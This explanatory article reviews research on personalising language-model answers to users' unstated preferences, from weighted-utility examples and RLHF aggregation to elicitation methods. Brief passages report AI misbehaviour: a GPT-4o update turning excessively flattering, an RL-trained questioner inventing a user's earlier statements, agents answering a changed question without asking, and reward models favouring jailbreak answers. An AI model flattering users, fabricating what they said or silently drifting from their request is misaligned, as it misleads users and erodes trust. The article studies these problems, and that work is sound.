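# Matching a language model's answers to a user's unstated preferences, by steering and other methods

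## What soft preferences are

A soft preference makes some answers better for a person without ruling the others out. People have soft preferences about most of what they ask an AI assistant, but seldom mention them. For example, two people might ask, "Where should I eat dinner?" One is short of money this month and doesn't mind noise. The other wants to be able to hear her friend and will pay a bit more for that. The best restaurant for one may not be the best for the other, but an assistant that knows nothing about either of them has no grounds for answering them differently. Personalisation, which means changing a model's answers to suit one identified user, is the attempt to supply those grounds and make the assistant act on them.

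A hard constraint, such as avoiding an allergen, rules out any answer that violates it, however good the answer is otherwise. A soft preference changes the ranking of the answers that remain.

### The dinner question in numbers

Suppose both diners are allergic to shellfish and three restaurants are open nearby. Restaurant C has prawns in everything, so it goes, even though it is the cheapest and quietest of the lot. That leaves A, which is cheap and loud, and B, which costs more and is peaceful. Give each restaurant a score from 0 to 1 for cheapness and for quiet, and give each diner two weights that add up to 1. A restaurant's value to a diner is then

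value = (weight on cheapness × cheapness) + (weight on quiet × quiet).

| Restaurant | Cheapness | Quiet | Value to her (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | Value to him (weights 0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

She should go to B and he should go to A. Nothing about the restaurants differs between the last two columns; only the weights moved, and the choice flipped. (Decision researchers call this kind of sum a multi-attribute utility model.)

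The better choice changes when the weight on cheapness passes 7/11, or about 0.64. The woman's weight is 0.6, so an assistant that guesses 0.65 will pick the wrong place for her, but her score only drops from 0.66 to 0.62. Sending the man to B lowers his score by 0.18. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with a user over a whole conversation, scores soft preferences similarly, in that missing one lowers the agent's reward without taking it to zero. This kind of partial loss doesn't apply to the prawns.

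### Four distinctions that run together

Preferences vary in four independent ways that people mix up in everyday talk. A preference is hard if it removes options and soft if it only reorders them. It is stated if the user has told the assistant about it, and unstated otherwise. It is strong or weak depending on how much it counts against other things, and stable or passing depending on how long it will last.

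Strong and hard preferences are the easiest to confuse. The man's preference for cheapness is strong, with a weight of 0.8. Yet a restaurant D that is slightly more expensive than A (0.75 for cheapness) but perfectly quiet (1.0) would score 0.80 for him and beat A. If he had a hard spending limit and D exceeded it, D would be ruled out however quiet it was.

People also confuse unstated preferences with soft ones. A latent preference is one that the user has but has not stated, so the assistant must infer it. It can still be a strict constraint, as when a diner forgets to mention an allergy. How strong a preference is also doesn't determine how long it lasts. Someone may fast for only a week but mildly prefer window seats for thirty years. Preferences can also be partly stated. In *UserBench* (2025), a test environment with simulated travellers, each traveller starts by giving only basic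 trip details and reveals the rest gradually, through hints.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shifting a chatbot's apparent tastes by changing its internal state as it writes, refers to users' "soft preferences" in the first sentence of its abstract and their "latent preferences" in the second. The 2026 text mostly uses "latent" and describes steering as a soft constraint. In the terms used here, that is closer to a preference, because steering doesn't rule out any options. Their formal model gives each user one number per dimension, for example on a scale from budget through neutral to luxury. This number captures the direction and strength of a preference, but not its hardness or how long it will last.

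### Cases that strain the definitions

A preference about the same subject, such as budget, can be hard on one occasion and soft on another. Thirty dollars may be all a person has on the 28th of the month and only what she would like to spend on the 2nd, yet she might ask for "around thirty dollars, please" on both days. Bo and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a user on a low income tells the assistant that she wants to treat herself and gets Michelin-starred restaurants she can't afford. She stated her soft preference but not her hard limit. When an assistant can't tell which it is dealing with, mistaking a limit for a soft preference is the worse error, because it can leave her with a bill she can't pay, rather than just a slightly worse dinner.

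People can't put some of their tastes into words. A person may pick out the right sort of restaurant from photographs in a second but be unable to say what the pictures have in common. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, a position paper from MIT (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), lists this tacit knowledge as one reason people give AI systems vague instructions. Bo and colleagues add that people need some idea of how much everyone else likes luxury before they can say how much they like it themselves. Users aren't holding these latent preferences back, and asking for a clearer prompt won't bring them out.

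Harder still is the preference that doesn't exist until the options are on the table. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of experiments that point this way. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

- a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24;
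- a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

When players had to choose between the bets, they split about evenly. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and the long shot got the higher price about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, a reversal of their earlier preference. If people already had a ranking and simply reported it, choosing and pricing would produce the same ranking. Slovic favours the explanation that naming a price draws attention to the money at stake, while choosing leads people to give the odds more weight. In a related experiment, reversals fell from 41% when the prizes were cash to 24% when they were things like a dinner for two at a good restaurant.

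Economists disliked this finding, and David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment around thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the fact that psychologists had run the studies. The reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding, but few people who ask an assistant for dinner tips face such penalties. Slovic himself states a more useful limit, which is that the constructive view applies to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who orders pizza every Friday probably doesn't construct that preference anew each week, but may well construct one when choosing dinner on a first night in a foreign city.

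Preferences that form during a choice may fade soon afterwards. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students rate features of a job, such as salary and commute, before they saw two offers, again as they chose, and again later. As the students chose, their ratings shifted to favour the offer they were picking. The ratings were back at baseline after a week in the first experiment, with 28 students, and within 15 minutes in the second, with 82. In the first experiment, however, students also rated how much weight each feature deserved, on a scale from 0 to 8. The weight on the chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.57 and was only 4.75 a week later, which was not a significant recovery. These were undergraduates choosing between imaginary jobs, so the exact times may not hold elsewhere. Still, an assistant that updates its picture of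 a user straight after a choice may be recording a preference that will soon fade.

This affects what an assistant can learn by asking. Jo and colleagues criticize machine learning research for mostly treating a user's intent as hidden but fixed, so that enough clarifying questions would recover it, whereas research on human-computer interaction treats people as working out what they want along the way. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests agents on simulated users of both kinds. Every model recommended well when given the full list of preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to learn them through conversation. In *AcCoRD*, direct questions can't reveal some preferences until the agent has shown the user something relevant. Showing it also influences what the user ends up wanting.

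People sometimes have preferences they would rather not have. Someone who is trying to drink less may still feel strongly drawn to the wine bar every evening, and his order history will reflect that. By the definitions above, this is a soft, strong, stable and perhaps unstated preference, but an assistant that served it faithfully wouldn't be helping him. Jo and colleagues use the term "false satisfaction" for an exchange that feels like a success but works against the user's longer-term goals. Slovic suggests that if preferences change so easily, people might as well change their own to their benefit. The weighted sum can't determine whether to serve this preference, because the weight that best predicts the man's next order differs from the weight he would pick for himself. He should be the one to decide which weight goes into the formula.

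### Why people leave preferences unsaid

Users often leave a preference out of the prompt even when it is settled and easy to name. One reason is that stating it takes effort. As Jo and colleagues point out, specifying what help would be useful means first thinking about one's own goals and doubts, and people tend to prefer a quick action with an immediate result. Users also misjudge what the model can do. Some leave out details because a fluent assistant looks as if it could fill them in by itself. Others underestimate how specific a request it can handle and make a generic one instead. Subramonyam, Pea and Pondoc (2023) list three things that a user may not know: what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, and what to expect back.

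The earlier abstract of *Steerable Chatbots* on Google's research site calls lay users "notoriously bad at prompt specification". There is better evidence that they are bad at it than that they are notorious for it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise try, and fail, to design prompts. In a survey of students in China, *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), 40% of those who commented on their difficulties described trouble getting the prompt to match what they meant. But only 12.8% of respondents wrote a substantive comment, and students who had no trouble had little reason to write one.

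Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, come closest to counting unstated preferences. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an assistant that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last wordings of each question that a researcher reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last wording included information missing from the first. The missing information included a preference, such as a criterion, a comparison or a format, in 33% of those 176 cases, a limit of time, place or population in 45%, and a technical term in 37%. Three people are too few to represent all users, and the method misses cases where a user accepts a mediocre answer without rewording the question.

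In the same paper, Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark questions. The agents' answers then met the original need less well, but the citations supported them about as well as before. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing. When they did notice, they often carried on without asking, and their searches drew less on the user's question and more on what the model had learned in training. The user gets a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question, so the failure is easy to miss.

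The largest study here is about medical symptoms rather than preferences. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and assigned most of them a chatbot to help. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group that could use any method and mostly chose internet search. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the needed information, though in 7 of those 16 the user supplied more later. Omission doesn't explain the whole gap, because the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, and many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o,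 Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions. But if people leave out symptoms they have just read about, they probably don't reliably mention preferences such as liking a quiet table.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes text one token at a time, and a preference can only show up in which tokens it produces. The model has no internal table that lists restaurants with a weight for each.

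The pieces are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks. The model turns each token of the conversation so far into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. At each layer the model computes an update for a token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update on:

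new vector = old vector + update.

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers in this stream and the others it computes along the way. Its weights, which are unrelated to the diners' weights above, are the numbers set by training. They normally stay the same for every user, while the activations are computed anew for each text.

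At the top of the stack the model converts the running vector of the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities: if token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again.

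Suppose the answer so far reads "Tonight I would go somewhere", and the only two possible continuations are "cheap", with a logit of 2, and "quiet", with a logit of 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Raising the logit of "quiet" by 2 swaps them. Activation steering, the method in Bo and colleagues, changes the logits indirectly. It adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model is writing, which changes the input to later layers and therefore the logits they produce.

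The softmax is also why an allergy needs different handling from a taste for quiet. It gives any token with a finite logit a probability above zero, so a push away from seafood makes the model suggest restaurant C rarely but can't rule it out. A developer can ban a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, but the model can still describe the restaurant by its street or its prawns. An allergy therefore requires a check of the finished answer.

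## How personalisation differs from aligning a model for everyone

A language model normally has the same weights for every user, so its developer has to choose how it should respond when there is no information about the user. Generic alignment means training a model to behave in ways meant to suit all its users, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Personalisation starts from the resulting model.

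### How many opinions become one score

RLHF goes like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that raters pick.
3. The original model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

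The reward model usually learns its scores through the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers *a* and *b* have rewards *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))).

This is the softmax again, applied to two answers instead of a vocabulary, and the probability of choosing each answer depends only on the gap between their rewards. Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one and 60 pick the short one. The reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

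Even this small lead matters, because training searches for the highest reward. A model trained hard on this reward gives everyone the short answer, and 40 people get the answer they rejected. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If that model wrote short and long answers equally often, it would write short ones 60% of the time after training with a penalty weight of 1, and about 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1. With the 60% mixture, chance decides who gets which length, so on average 52 people in 100 would get what they wanted, compared with 60 if every answer were short.

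The reward also doesn't show why the raters split. The gap would be 0.41 if 60 people always wanted short answers and 40 always wanted long ones, or if all 100 were undecided and each picked the short answer six times out of ten. Knowing who was asking would let an assistant please everyone in the first case, but wouldn't help in the second.

The training data may also come from very few people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report that five contractors supplied half the data for an early OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for one at Anthropic. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that such training already personalises models haphazardly, to people who aren't the users. Both projects predate ChatGPT, so the numbers may be different today.

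### Why pooled ratings behave like an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

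Adding a third answer to the example, a long one with a table, shows why this matters. The 60 people who prefer short answers rank the short one first, the plain long one second and the one with a table last. The other 40 rank the plain long one first, the one with a table second and the short one last.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats long | Beats long with a table | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
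| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long with a table | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now wins because the developer added another answer to the comparisons, and the long answer easily beat it. The raters' preferences between short and long haven't changed, and 60 out of 100 still rank the short one first. So RLHF doesn't reliably give the majority what it wants either.

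Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 pretended to prefer the table to the plain long answer, the long answer's count would fall to 59.5% and the short answer would win.

The count also leaves out how much people care. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 students in 100 lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while 20 gain 50 points. The average student gains 9.2 points, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even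 with unlimited comparisons.

Pooling works better when hidden differences shift the value of every answer by random amounts from the same distribution, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. But that ranking still only identifies the answer that is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that returns a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can use a wide spread to detect disagreement. A personal assistant would still have to find out which side of the disagreement the current user is on.

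### What changes when the target is one user

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as conditioning the model's next-token probability on the user. A language model ordinarily computes p(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎), the probability of token *w*ₜ given the tokens before it, and personalisation changes this to p(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎, *U*ᵢ), where *U*ᵢ stands for the user.

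With that term in place, the person who asked for the answer also judges it, and the preferences of the 60 can no longer override those of the 40. RLHF raters, by contrast, judge answers on behalf of strangers and follow the developer's guidelines.

Personalisation also requires different data. Strangers' choices reveal little about a particular user, so the assistant needs evidence from her, such as something she said, a rating she gave or a pattern in her past conversations. It has none of this at cold start, when the user is new. Some researchers train a separate reward model for each user, which takes many ratings per person.

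Developers who don't know a user's preferences could guess them from a group label, such as an income bracket. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested group labels in *ALIGN* by prompting four models to answer US opinion poll questions as members of a given group. Average accuracy rose for all four, from 47.6% to 54.4% for one small Mistral model but only from 58.6% to 58.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. When Llama 3.3 answered as people earning $100,000 or more, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%. These are older models, and newer ones may use labels better. But even a perfect description of high earners as a group wouldn't be enough to predict what one of them wants.

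Personalisation also changes what counts as success. In a pooled test, the model that answers everyone briefly scores a respectable 60%, and the 40 unhappy people count as an acceptable result of pleasing the rest. Under personalisation, those 40 are failures that the assistant could have avoided, and opposite answers to the same prompt can both be right. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that the user would endorse a personalised answer on reflection, particularly when the system learns from her behaviour rather than from what she says. The man whose order history keeps pointing to the wine bar, for example, might not want it recommended if he thought about it.

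Personalisation also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad answer. With generic alignment it's the developer, who chose the raters, wrote their guidelines and trained the model. If a personalised assistant sends a woman to a restaurant she can't afford, the cause might be her own instruction, a wrong guess about her, or a bad recommendation based on a correct guess. She bears some responsibility if she set the preference herself, but if the system inferred it without telling her, the company that built the system should be responsible.

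### Three kinds of pluralism

Personalisation is one way of serving people who disagree, and there are others. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralistic model:

- An **Overton** pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
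- A **steerable** pluralistic model takes a question together with an attribute, such as a culture or a value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute.
- A **distributional** pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would give it.

The two diners from earlier could go to restaurant A, which is cheap and loud, or B, which is quieter and more expensive. An Overton model would describe both and explain who might like each. A steerable model, steered to the man's priority, which is mostly price, would recommend A to him. If 60% of the city preferred A, a distributional model would recommend it 60% of the time, regardless of who asked.

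Personalisation belongs with steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly places it there. The fit is imperfect because the definition has no scale for how strongly a person holds a preference, and it treats the attribute as given, whereas an assistant often has to infer it. Sorensen and colleagues come closer by proposing a type of benchmark that would test whether one model can serve many different weightings of the same goals. One version uses a weighted sum, like the one for the diners, though they concede that many philosophers think some values can't be traded off this way. This objection is serious for goals such as justice and mercy, but less so for price and noise.

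Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but poor at serving individuals. With the 60/40 split over answer length, a model that matched the population perfectly would please only 52 people in 100. Distributional pluralism can still be used to measure how alignment training changes a model's range of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models with people's survey answers before and after such training, using a distance where 0 means a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US respondents grew from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also grew in almost every other comparison, apart from GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are at least two years old. The result suggests that alignment narrows what a model says by default, which makes steering more necessary, but it doesn't show whether an aligned model is hard to steer.

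An Overton answer, which covers the range of reasonable answers, is a sensible fallback at cold start because the user can pick from it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write such answers, whereas an earlier system combined several models. The approach doesn't suit some preferences, such as length, because an answer that includes both a short and a long version is itself long. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance if the range of answers treated as "reasonable" is too wide.

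*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty", but few people would want that sovereignty to be absolute, so somebody must decide what users may steer towards.

### Which behaviour may vary, and who decides

Kirk and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper for personalisation within bounds. Users gain autonomy and more useful answers when they can shape a model, but some ways of shaping it hurt other people, and small effects on individuals can add up across a society. The paper therefore proposes three tiers, each with a different decision-maker:

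- The law rules out the worst personalisation, such as a model that produces child abuse material or incites genocide. No company or user can waive this.
- Within the law, each provider sets limits on behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. One company might let users tune a model towards far-right or far-left values, while another allows only more centrist positions.
- Users control everything else, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

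A rule in a higher tier acts as a hard constraint on the tiers below it. Results from Siththaranjan and colleagues support keeping such rules out of the weighted sum. They trained reward models on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. The model trained on both kinds of ratings did so for 25.1%, because a harmful answer could make up in helpfulness what it lost in safety. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so harmlessness ratings weren't enough by themselves.

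Restaurant choices fall almost entirely within the user's tier. Medical triage, which Ravichandran and colleagues also tested, is a harder case. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. A Mistral model with no special instructions treated the thief first. When the researchers set it to weigh how much each patient deserves help, it treated the other person first because of his greater "moral merit". In software terms this is a preference setting like any other, but it affects the patients, not the person who chooses it. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like if they don't harm others. On that principle, a doctor's personal view of thieves shouldn't change who gets treated. When deciding whether to follow a user's preference here, it is more useful to ask who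 could be harmed than whether the user feels strongly.

One objection to bounds is that they impose the provider's values. Kirk and colleagues criticise the fact that a few developers and researchers dictate how models behave, yet their middle tier leaves disputed cases to those same companies, which may decide on the basis of "strategic priorities or profit motives". Users can switch to a provider with different limits, but that won't help much if the large providers all set similar ones. Sorensen and colleagues admit that any list of permitted attributes will be somewhat arbitrary.

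The opposite worry is that loose bounds let users cut themselves off from other views. Someone who always gets answers that match his politics, for example, may come to overestimate how many people agree with him. Kirk and colleagues base this concern mainly on research into social media, search engines and recommender systems, so it was a prediction about chatbots rather than a finding. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper that favours personalisation, still lists filter bubbles, manipulation and "value lock-in" among its serious risks.

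Tighter limits on personalisation ease the worry that users will be sealed off from other views, but add to the worry that values will be imposed on them. These worries conflict less if the limits protect facts and leave taste and opinion alone. One user could then ask for the best case for rent control and another for the best case against it, and they would get opposite essays that quote the same rents.

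### What OpenAI lets users change

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and its April 2025 edition stated an aim to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the assistant, as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the rules rank. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. For example, the assistant can roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse.

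The defaults for tone and style can change without an explicit instruction, so an assistant may start writing shorter answers for a user who keeps cutting them down. Those for truthfulness and objectivity can change only with one because, in OpenAI's words, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The assistant therefore shouldn't infer that a user likes good news and start supplying more of it.

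This adds to Kirk and colleagues' tiers, which settle what a user may change but not how. It matters for latent preferences, which come without any instruction, and for activation steering, which Bo and colleagues value because it works beneath the prompt. A steering vector that only made answers shorter would fit OpenAI's rule, but one that also made the model more inclined to agree with the user about facts would break it. The conversation would contain no instruction to show why the answers had changed.

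The rule deals with only part of each worry. Users can still ask for a one-sided point of view within the safety limits, so they can knowingly shut out other views. As for imposed values, OpenAI says it has models follow a ranking of instructions, instead of judging each one by its benefit to society, because it wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But someone still has to decide which rules are hard and which are defaults. OpenAI's own staff approve the final text, although the company collects public feedback and says this has led to many changes. The main changes it lists for the 18 August 2026 update concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, rather than customisation.

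Published rules also describe what a company intends, and models can fall short of them. OpenAI says its Model Spec usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour and that its production models don't yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery at the time.

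## Inferring what a user prefers

A personal assistant can learn what a user prefers from her answers to its questions, her choices between two responses, her edits to its drafts, things she has written, or her passing remarks. These sources are listed roughly from the most effort for the user to the least. Later sources are also harder to interpret, because she is less often trying to tell the assistant what she likes.

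### Direct questions

A question works at cold start, and it can bring out an allergy before the prawns arrive. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do the asking, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked one of three kinds of question:

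- a made-up case to judge, such as an article with a title and description;
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person likes reading about health;
- an open-ended question, such as what hobbies the person has and why.

Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and some labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants in all. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every topic, although the difference wasn't significant for the bread. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

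People can be wrong about their own preferences even when they answer honestly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 comparisons between situations in which an AI might offer to draft something. They ranked urgency as most important, but the effort of writing predicted their choices and urgency didn't. Predictions from their behaviour were right 61.3% of the time, slightly better than the 57.7% for predictions from what they said.

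### Choosing the question

An assistant that asks questions at random will mostly ask about things the user doesn't care about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which each task had 15 possible preferences, such as level of detail or use of analogies, and a typical user cared about two to four. If a user cares about three, five random questions will cover one of them on average.

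Their method, CAPE, uses the fact that preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It works like this:

1. Before meeting the user, the system fits a small statistical model to other people's complete preference profiles. The model represents each person by a hidden variable *z*, which can be thought of as a type of user.
2. For each possible question *c*, the system calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about *z*:

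   gain(*c*) = H(*z*) − E[H(*z* | answer to *c*)],

   where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the answers the user might give.
3. It asks the question with the largest gain, updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, and repeats until it has asked five questions.
4. It predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes this to a language model, which writes the answer.

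CAPE's answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE's statistical model has about 12,000 parameters and the language model has 8 billion, so knowing which preferences go together seems to matter more here than size. However, the users were simulated and gave minimal answers. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them, whereas a real person would probably object.

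Asking a user bad questions about their preferences can lead to a worse answer than asking none. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that fitted the user less well than a generic answer.

### The value of one question

Even a good question costs the user time, so the assistant needs some way to decide when to guess. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a standard rule from decision theory:

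net value of a question = expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between restaurants A (cheap and loud) and B (quieter and more expensive) from the earlier example, and thinks the user is equally likely to be either of two people. The first puts a weight of 0.8 on cheapness, so A is worth 0.76 to him and B is worth 0.58. The second puts a weight of 0.8 on quiet, so A is worth 0.34 to her and B is worth 0.82. If the assistant has to guess, it should pick B, which is worth 0.70 on average. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, the average rises to 0.79. Asking therefore adds 0.09, so the assistant should ask if the effort of answering takes away only 0.05.

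Now suppose the second person puts a weight of only 0.4 on quiet, like the woman in the original example. The best guess is A, with an average value of 0.69. If the assistant asks and the person answers truthfully, the average rises to 0.71. The gain is only 0.02, so the assistant should guess. It is as uncertain as before, but a wrong guess does less harm.

Choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove, as CAPE does, cannot separate two questions that remove the same amount, even if only one is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that estimates the value of its best question and of its best immediate answer, and asks only if the question has the higher value. An allergy usually justifies a question even when it is unlikely, since a 2% chance of losing 10 points is an expected loss of 0.2 points.

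Unreliable answers also lower the value of asking. If users in the first example describe themselves correctly only 80% of the time, the question is worth 0.024 instead of 0.09, and the assistant should guess rather than ask. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of users, in which enough noise makes it best to ask nothing. People predicted their own choices poorly in the study by Lai and colleagues, so answers could fairly often be too unreliable to justify asking.

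The value of a question is harder to calculate when the assistant can ask several, because a question that reveals little by itself may be worth asking if its answer leads to a better one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) builds the value of information into training, so that the assistant learns to ask clarifying questions within the effort the user chooses to put in.

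### Forced choices between two answers

Picking one of two answers takes less thought than describing a preference. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026), a tutoring system with six teaching styles shows a simulated student two answers to each question and learns from the student's choice. It also uses earlier students' choices to predict what a new student will like. However, the user has to read two answers, and while the system is still learning, both may be in styles she dislikes. Her choice also doesn't show whether either answer is good.

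*Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asks users to choose between paired statements. One pair contrasts a liking for sarcastic humour in almost any context with a preference for sincere, empathetic language. Each choice slightly adjusts the user's score for a trait such as sarcasm, and the scores are meant to control steering vectors. Earlier versions used surveys, which few people completed, and a chat, which about 20% of users left after a few exchanges.

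In a small pilot, twenty people answered about ten questions each, usually within three minutes. Between 70% and 85% of participants thought adding a vector brought the style closer to what they wanted. But Watson and colleagues made these vectors from texts that several participants had liked or disliked, rather than from the ten choices, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the choices alone would be enough. The models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, were also old and small. The researchers call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive", which seems right.

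### Edits to drafts

People who use an assistant to write often fix its drafts before sending them, so their edits provide evidence of what they prefer with little extra effort. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a test setting called PRELUDE around this idea. A user gives the assistant a document to summarise or notes for an email, and edits the result. The assistant's score is the total amount of editing, measured as the smallest number of tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace, so a lower score is better.

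Their method, CIPHER, learns a written description of the user's preference, such as "bullet points, brief":

1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER converts it to a vector and finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five in one version. Each has a description stored with it.
2. A language model merges these descriptions into one. For the first document, there is nothing to merge and the description is blank.
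3. The model writes a draft with the description in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are very small, CIPHER stores the description it just used. Otherwise, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the edits, and CIPHER stores that.

The model's weights never change, and the user can read the descriptions and correct them. Looking up similar documents matters because the same person may want bullet points for an encyclopedia article and a playful story for a news item. The totals over 200 documents show how much it matters:

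| Method | Edits to summaries (tokens) | Edits to emails (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated each time | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, with five earlier documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

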